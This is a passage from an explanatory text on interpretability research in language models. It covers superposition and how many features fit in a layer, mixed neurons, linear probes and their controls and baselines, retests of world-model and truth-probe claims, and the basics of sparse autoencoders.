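The hidden state in these experiments has no nonlinearity of its own, so its coordinates are no more special than those of the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When features were active 5–8% of the time, all five neurons were mixed and together represented eight features. At intermediate frequencies, both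 kinds of neuron appeared in the same network. Elhage and colleagues point out that the experiment has a serious weakness, because the hidden ReLU isn't useful for the task and the network uses it only when necessary.

### How many features fit

A high-dimensional space has room for far more directions that barely overlap than a plane does. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a dot product of typical size $1/\sqrt m$, because it is a sum of many small terms that are as often negative as positive. That size is 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

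Large overlaps also quickly become rare as the number of dimensions $m$ grows. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}$, so one can draw about $e^{m\epsilon^2/4}$ directions before expecting any pair to overlap by more than $\epsilon$. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions if overlaps must stay below 0.1, and more than $10^{17}$ if they may reach 0.2.

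A layer can't necessarily use that many features, because several may be active on one token and their overlaps add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow at most $k$ of $n$ features to be active, with values between $-1$ and 1. The layer must store the features as a sum of directions, and one fixed linear probe per feature must recover its value to within $\epsilon$ on every such input. They prove that a number of dimensions of order

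$$m \sim k^2 \log n$$

is enough, and that at least order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

is necessary, provided $n$ exceeds $5k^3/\epsilon^2$. The constants depend on $\epsilon$. The total number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially many. The number active at once is much more expensive, because $k$ overlaps can all have the same sign. Each must then be smaller than $\epsilon/k$, and shrinking overlaps by a factor of $k$ takes about $k^2$ times as many dimensions.

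For a million features and an error below 0.5, random directions meet this standard in about 22,000 dimensions if ten features are active at once. With thirty active, they need about 200,000, more than any current model has. But these figures cover the worst case. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and thirty active features in 4,096 dimensions typically disturb a reading by only about 0.09. So the theorem doesn't show that language models are too narrow for superposition. Its lower bound also holds only up to an unspecified constant, so a more careful arrangement than random directions might need far fewer than 200,000 dimensions.

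Reading features linearly takes more dimensions than searching for the sparsest explanation of the hidden state. Compressed sensing shows that $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough for a decoder that runs such a search, but a transformer layer has no obvious way to run one. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each probe hardly helps, so their limit is relevant to what a single neuron can read from the residual stream.

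In their proof, the direction that writes a feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the probes that read the other features, but it can overlap heavily with the directions that write those features.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to. Superposition is one explanation of it, and rotation is another. If features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons, every neuron looks mixed even though the features don't overlap, as in the earlier example of two concepts in a plane. Shi and colleagues therefore leave neurons out of their definition of superposition, which requires that feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover each feature.

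A neuron can also look mixed because people have chosen the wrong concepts to describe it. A 2023 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a model describes things by combining simpler properties. Suppose three neurons respond to red, round and edible things, and together distinguish eight kinds of object. The passages that most activate the "red" neuron might be about fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, so someone sorting them by object would call the neuron polysemantic. But the model is storing three features in three dimensions, without superposition.

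Some information may not correspond to a single direction. For example, a neuron might fire when text is either French or formal, but not both. It would then fire on casual French and formal English, which look like an arbitrary mixture even though the neuron follows a simple rule. Concepts that need several dimensions, or that lie along a curve, can be misleading in a similar way.

Mixing may even be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on small networks with enough neurons for every feature. The random initial weights can start two features off towards the same neuron, and training that rewards sparse activations or adds noise can then keep them there. If each of 100 features settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though most neurons would be unused. Cammarata's explanation of the mixed InceptionV1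 neurons doesn't require a shortage of neurons either. It combines problems in the architecture with neurons gradually extending to related things.

These explanations predict different mixtures. Superposition tends to combine things that rarely occur together, gradual extension combines related things, and accidents should produce different combinations each time someone retrains the same model. It should be possible to compare these explanations in a language model, but Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each contributes to the mixing there.

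### Storing features and computing with them

The networks described so far mostly store features and return them. A residual stream is similar because it carries the outputs of earlier layers to later ones. MLP neurons have to compute new features from the old ones, and it's much less clear that they can do this in superposition. Interference entering a neuron passes through the nonlinearity, and later layers may build on the result.

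Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can compute on features in superposition. They trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. Without sharing neurons between features, this takes two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. When features were sparse and there were fewer neurons than that, the trained networks shared them. In one arrangement, a neuron that served one feature also raised the output for another, and a second neuron pushed that output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero.

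In theory, superposition could greatly reduce the number of neurons needed for computation, though by less than it reduces the dimensions needed for storage. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit study tasks such as computing $m'$ different pairwise ANDs, each of which is 1 when both of its inputs are 1. They prove that a network able to perform any task in such a family needs on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons and $m'\log m'$ parameters. Storing the answers takes only about $\log m'$ dimensions. For a million ANDs, the bound is around 4,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million at one neuron per AND. A network built for one particular task may need fewer.

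Training may not find such solutions, and one promising example turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The network's error was lower than it would have been if the network had computed 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the other 50, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

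Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The network had a residual connection, and its inputs passed through a random embedding whose directions were not quite perpendicular. The network was therefore really learning the target

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of each input into the others' answers. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. It did not survive when they moved an already trained network to the clean task either. As they strengthened the mixing, the advantage grew up to a point and then shrank. They didn't fully work out how the network exploited the mixing, but nearly all of its gain evidently came from there.

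The same task does produce shared computation under a different loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, the network still computed half the functions and dropped the rest. Under the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested.

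Higher powers penalize large errors more heavily. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so dropping a function completely becomes much worse than computing everything slightly wrong. Language models train on neither loss, and it's hard to say which is the better guide to them.

### The stream without the neurons

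In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (November 2026), Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. Her claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

The strongest of her four reasons is that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons of a single layer do. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and all of them write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap. The neurons of one layer outnumber the stream's dimensions, so nothing comparable forces overlap among them.

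Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Shi and colleagues describe a design by Hänni and others for long computations in superposition, which alternates layers that compute with extra layers that clean up errors. When at most two inputs are active, Adler and Shavit's design instead recovers each answer exactly and encodes it again, so errors don't build up. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which disturbing a large language model's activations gave some evidence of error correction for specific features. If transformers already correct errors, using superposition in the neurons may take fewer extra resources than Linsefors expects.

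Her remaining reason is empirical. VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This supports her view if VPD finds nearly all the components. But a method that missed rare components, or merged several into one, would give the same result even in a model that used superposition.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but this isn't a conclusive objection, because a fact doesn't need its own neuron. For example, a neuron for basketball players could contribute to what a model knows about every player. Counting neurons may also be a poor way to estimate how much a model can know, since Adler and Shavit's bound on parameters is much higher than their bound on neurons.

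If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's clean neurons and the overlapping directions of the toy models could both exist in different parts of the same network. Researchers could then read MLP neurons directly but would still need probes or dictionaries for the residual stream. Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

### From toy models to language models

The toy models showed that gradient descent can produce superposition without anyone designing it, that superposition improves a network's performance when features are sparse, and that a shortage of dimensions can produce mixed neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. In the toy models, they had chosen what the features were, how many there were and how often each was active, all of which are unknown in a language model.

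Directions certainly overlap at the output of a language model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and reads the score for each along its own direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and others treated tokens as features and predicted that a model's loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as its width $m$ grows. In open models the loss fell roughly as $1/m^{0.91}$, which is close to the prediction. But the measurements of overlap come from the output end of the model, where the features are known, so they don't show what happens in the middle layers.

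Direct evidence from inside a trained transformer is only starting to appear. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) look for connections between features that exist only because the features overlap in the residual stream, and that either do nothing for the model or make it worse. They trained a one-layer transformer, broke it down into connections between tokens, features and outputs, and scored each connection by how much it changed the output and whether the change helped. Anthropic had earlier seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens and suggested, without testing the idea, that these were interference. Turner and colleagues say that before their study, nobody could point to specific examples of interference in a trained transformer.

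Shi and colleagues explain why we can't detect computation in superposition by testing whether the AND of two features can be read from a layer's activations. With enough neurons, a suitable random, untrained MLP layer already makes every pairwise AND of its sparse inputs approximately readable by a linear map. A successful reading would therefore show that the information was available, but not that the network had learned to use it.

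## Linear probes and what they can decode

If features overlap in the residual stream, no single coordinate will show whether a text is in French, but projecting the activations onto the right direction might. A linear probe learns that direction from labelled examples. Researchers have used probes on neural networks since 2016 and have found ways that probes can mislead.

### Training a probe

To look for "is in French", we might collect 1,000 French passages and 1,000 in other languages, run the model over all of them and record the residual stream at one layer. This gives a vector for every token, and we combine these into one vector $x$ per passage. The probe then computes

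$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the passage is in French. Training adjusts only the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, and leaves the language model alone. Finally, we measure the probe's accuracy on passages that we kept out of training. Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best. They should choose that layer on a third set of passages, because the best of 80 layers on the test set will look good partly by luck.

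For a quantity such as latitude, the usual method is ridge regression, which drops $\sigma$ and fits a straight line. If the rows of $A$ are the activations and $y$ holds the true values,

$$w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y .$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter $w$, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the training data. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) used this method to predict GPT-4.1-mini's scores of how complex passages were. On the small open model Pythia-70M, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72. A small neural network in place of the linear probe reached 0.74, so it captured little that the linear probe had missed.

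The negative examples largely determine what a probe learns. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect any person if the negative examples are random words, or anything political if they are the names of other people.

A probe's test score can also be misleading if related examples appear in both the training and test data. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict when songs, films and books came out. They kept each artist's works on the same side of the split so that a probe couldn't predict the decade by recognising the artist. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identified which concept a fine-tuned model was hiding. Activations from the same fine-tuned model appeared on both sides of the split, so the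 probes may have partly recognised the model instead of the concept.

### From many tokens to one vector

The simplest choices for $x$ are the activation at the last token and the average activation over all tokens. For a linear probe, the reading of the average activation equals the average of the readings of the individual tokens. If one token in a passage of 100 has a reading of 10 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.1, and the probe will probably miss that token. Taking the highest reading instead would catch it, but a single accidental high reading could then decide the result for a long document.

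An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has a second vector $q$, which sets the weight of each token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t x_t + b\Big).$$

If $q\cdot x_t$ is 5 at the important token and 0 at the other 99, that token gets a weight of 0.6 and the pooled reading is 6 instead of 0.1. This requires learning twice as many parameters from the same labels.

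It can be hard to tell which token's activations to probe. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the date of a newspaper headline better from a full stop added after it than from its last word, apparently because the model gathers information about a sentence at the punctuation that ends it. Averaging activations over a whole passage avoids the choice but gives a weaker result because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a neuron that fires only on French nouns will then look like a neuron for French in general.

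### How a correlated property tilts the direction

The quickest way to get $w$ is to take the difference between the two classes' average activations, as in steering. Logistic regression instead finds the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability. Neither method can distinguish the labeled property from another property that always accompanies it.

Suppose the direction $(1, 0)$ in a model's activations represents whether a statement is true. The direction $(0, 1)$ represents, twice as strongly, whether the statement mentions things that often occur together, such as Paris and France. We train on statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Poland", so the true ones all lie at $(1, 2)$ and the false ones at $(-1, -2)$. Both methods find the direction $(1, 2)$, which is closer to the association direction than to the truth direction, and both classify every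 new statement of this type correctly.

"Paris is not in France" is false but mentions associated things, so it lies at $(-1, 2)$. Its reading is $-1 + 4 = 3$, so the probe classifies it as true. "Paris is not in Poland" lies at $(1, -2)$, and the probe classifies it as false. The probe gets every negated statement wrong. If we add an equal number of negated statements to the training data, the average true statement moves to $(1, 0)$ and the average false one to $(-1, 0)$, so the difference between them points exactly along the truth axis.

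*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where the difference of means and logistic regression give different directions. Truth again lies along $(1, 0)$, but the other property is now equally common in true and false statements, and it adds or subtracts twice $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference of means is still $(1, 0)$. Along this direction, a true statement reads 2.2 or $-0.2$, depending on the other property, and the probe mislabels half of all statements. Logistic regression finds $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the other property's direction, so every true statement reads 0.8 and every false one reads $-0.8$. This probe classifies every statement correctly, but the direction to add to an activation to change only its truth value is still $(1, 0)$.

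Logistic regression is often better for detection, while the difference of means is often a better guess at what the model adds to the residual stream. We can also turn the difference of means into a good detector by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, a method that dates from 1936. With plenty of data and equal covariances in the two classes, this gives the same direction as logistic regression.

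### Random labels

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself, from activations that do little more than identify the current word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible labels, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They define

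$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. The 71.2% shows that even a linear probe memorized a great deal. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on parts of speech are almost no evidence about ELMo.

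*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for such a control task would simply memorize each word's label. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The paper still accepts that probes need controls, and later work has designed the control around the most likely shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better than their controls.

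A probe that detects the wrong property can be just as selective as one that detects the target property, because random labels break the link between the activations and everything that accompanies the real label, including properties nobody meant to test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

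### Task format and simple text baselines

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using 250 questions of each kind. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40, but each kind of question came from a different benchmark with its own vocabulary and layout. When they removed from the activations everything that a linear fit could predict from the benchmark, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

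That fall was inevitable because every deductive question came from one benchmark, every inductive question from another and every abductive question from a third, so removing the benchmark also removes the kind of reasoning. Data like these therefore can't show whether the probe detected reasoning or, as the paper's title claims, format instead. This is a serious problem because Sahoo and colleagues describe taking each class from its own dataset as standard practice. A better dataset would pose each kind of reasoning problem in each format.

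It's also worth training a classifier on the text alone. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of such a classifier the floor, and the best score anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} .$$

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.8 closes half of the gap.

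In 2024, Chen and others reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. Garg finds that a classifier using only short sequences of words or letters from the conversations scores 92–98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal these attributes. The model may still represent the attributes, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) similarly compared its probes, which distinguish tests from real use, with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

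### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary probe can give weight to every coordinate, so its accuracy doesn't show how many of them encode a concept. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on the activations of one MLP layer at a time and limited each probe to $k$ neurons, varying $k$ from 256 down to 1. If a probe using one neuron is as accurate as one using 256, the concept is aligned with the neuron basis.

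The hard part is choosing the neurons, since a layer with 8,192 of them has about 92 billion possible triples. They first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small $k$, an exact algorithm then found the best subset of these. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, trained again on those and repeated. They judged the result by its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ (the specificity and sensitivity described earlier):

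$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They tested for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. These models are small by current standards, and their neurons have no gates.

In the middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to decode a feature. One neuron responded to French text. Another, in the 1-billion-parameter model, responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in the smallest model, the prediction loss rose by 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, zeroing one raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%, so that model evidently depends much less on any one neuron for French.

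They did not claim to have proved that these neurons were monosemantic. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages. A neuron for scientific paper titles had an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the full dataset. The rest came from section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that responded to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly on the probing data, but on a larger body of text they also responded to a great many unrelated phrases.

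The summed activation of three of these neurons nevertheless separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose, for example, that each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security" and up to 4 on some other phrases, and that no two neurons respond to the same other phrase. No single neuron is a reliable detector, but the sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 4 for anything else.

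Gurnee and colleagues considered this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. It fits the toy models well, because only one pair of words can end at a given token, and features that never occur together are the easiest to overlap. Neurons in the early layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which a simple theoretical construction of superposition predicts.

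This is good evidence that combinations of mixed neurons can carry clean information, but it doesn't show how the neurons became mixed. Cammarata's recursive generalization is one possibility. A concept may also need several neurons because it is a composition, or because the model has split it up, as when a probe for athletes combines one neuron for each sport.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept. Facts about people and programming languages became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some of the simplest properties of the text were more concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace a neuron for words in capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Cammarata's car neurons in InceptionV1 changed with size in a similar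 way.

### Retests of well-known results

Some of the best-known claims about what language models represent come from probes that can use any number of activation coordinates. Garg compared several of these probes with simple baselines. The scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain, for probes that predict coordinates, and accuracy for the rest.

| What the probe predicts | Simple baseline | Published probes |
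|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Truth of Spanish translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. Probes on the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures. A nonlinear probe was hardly better. Gurnee and Tegmark argued that language models have basic ingredients of a world model.

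They also tested whether the map came from the probe rather than the model. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the labels. So they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The predictions for places in the missing country were worse but still well above chance, and they tended to be in roughly the right direction but not in the right place.

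Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that often appear near it. The averaged vectors of the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. This comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because Barenholtz supplied the right article for each name, while Llama 2 has to infer which place a name refers to.

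A rule that puts every place at the average location of its country scores 0.96, better than any of the probes. Within countries, Llama 2's predictions correlated only weakly with the real positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average location. Llama 2 still contains more location information than the word vectors. Half of its predictions were within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

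*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why both methods work. How often two place names occur together in text depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and this is enough to produce a map-like arrangement in both word vectors and language models. The activations therefore do contain a map, but a model could learn it from word statistics without anything more like a world model, and we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether that is what happened.

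**Truth.** Marks and Tegmark used simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. This is a strong result because a classifier that had only learned how numbers are worded would have no basis for judging the Spanish statements. The probes also weren't just detecting probable text. True negated statements are usually less probable than false ones, and probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on them.

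Earlier truth probes had failed on sentences containing "not", as in the worked example. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data helped. They also found that the problem went away in the later layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in the opposite direction from their negations, but in later layers both sets separated in the same direction.

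Later work has given mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalized well to question answering, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently under negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer reliably. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models on statements that were true, false, or neither, and found that probes with only two labels often confidently classified the last group as true or false.

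*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained new probes on each kind of unusual text instead of reusing old ones. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less similar to the model's training data, so poor generalization by the probes isn't the only cause.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile the conflicting results. Models seem to have some directions that track truth across many domains and others that work only in one. A probe's training data determines which kind it finds. Training on varied data should therefore help, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that it did in an earlier study that used more than 40 datasets. But a probe could still miss a new kind of lie.

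In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million random games, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still uses it as a test case. Its input is only the list of moves, not the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the model's activations but that linear probes did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

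*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the problem was the labels, and that linear probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Suppose the model represents a disc belonging to the player about to move with a direction $d$, and an opponent's disc with $-d$. A black disc then adds $d$ when black is about to move and $-d$ when white is. These contributions cancel over many positions, so a linear probe for "black" can't use $d$, but a nonlinear probe can combine $d$ with whose turn it is.

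With the new labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth. Garg's baseline for Othello accounts for who placed each disc but ignores all flips, so the probe's higher accuracy shows that the activations also contain the effects of flips. A linear probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong concept to probe for.

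### Decoding and use

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Some of the studies above looked for evidence that the model does use it. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights lay close to the probe's direction. Changing the activation of one such neuron in Llama-2-7B changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

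A probe may also rely on different parts of an activation than the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations of Gemma 2 9B into latents. They ranked the latents by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists.

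## How sparse dictionaries are learned and what they found

Dictionary learning, unlike probing, doesn't need labels. It takes a large collection of activations and looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, so that each activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. In the formula of the linear representation hypothesis, $h = b + x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, we know only $h$, and training has to find everything on the right-hand side.

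If neurons seem to mix features because of superposition, a dictionary with more directions than the activations have dimensions ought to separate those features. But dictionaries could be useful even if that explanation is wrong. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that any faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition of activations would be worth having.

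### Encoder, decoder and loss

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer whose output should match its input. The hidden units are the latents. For an activation $x$,

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The formula on the left is the encoder. Each latent takes the dot product of the activation with its own direction $e_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and sets negative results to zero. The formula on the right is the decoder. It multiplies each dictionary direction $d_i$ by the latent's activation $f_i$, then adds up the results and a constant vector $c$. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts these weights to minimize

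$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

on average over millions or billions of activations. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum, called the L1 penalty, makes every bit of latent activation costly, so most latents end up at zero on most tokens.

Each $d_i$ must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of $d_i$, so this rescaling doesn't change the penalty.

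The width of an SAE is its number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 and increases the reconstruction error, so researchers compare SAEs by their error at the same L0. But they may learn nothing from a dictionary even if its error and L0 are both low. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each activation.

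Some algorithms are better than an SAE at finding the sparsest sum of features that matches an activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several and chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger search might recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE is less likely to do this because its encoder does roughly what one MLP layer can do.

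### Three directions in a plane

The encoder is simple enough to fail even when the dictionary is perfect. Take three unit vectors at 120° to each other:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two directions is $-\tfrac12$. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder ("tied weights"), with all biases zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used this design, except that its biases were not all zero.

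If the input is $d_1$, the three dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $d_1$ exactly.

Now let features 1 and 2 both be present, so that the input is $d_1 + d_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The dot products are

$$d_1\cdot(d_1+d_2) = 1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12, \qquad d_2\cdot(d_1+d_2) = \tfrac12, \qquad d_3\cdot(d_1+d_2) = -1 .$$

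After ReLU the latents are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0, and the output is $\tfrac12(d_1+d_2)$. This output points in the right direction but has half the correct length, because each feature lowers the other's reading by $\tfrac12$. The squared error is $\tfrac14$.

The dictionary could rebuild this input exactly with latents of 1, 1 and 0, but the encoder doesn't produce these values because it computes each latent separately. Untying the weights wouldn't help. For latent 1 to be 1 when feature 1 is alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, $e_1$ would have to be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is the zero vector.

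The vector $d_1 + d_2$ is also ambiguous, because it equals $-d_3$. If the model used $-d_3$ to represent the opposite of feature 3, this SAE would encode it as features 1 and 2 at half strength. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most overlaps are far smaller, but dozens of latents may be active on a token, and the errors accumulate.

Most later SAEs leave the encoder and decoder weights untied. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. This fits the earlier distinction between a direction for reading a concept and a direction for writing it.

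### Dead latents

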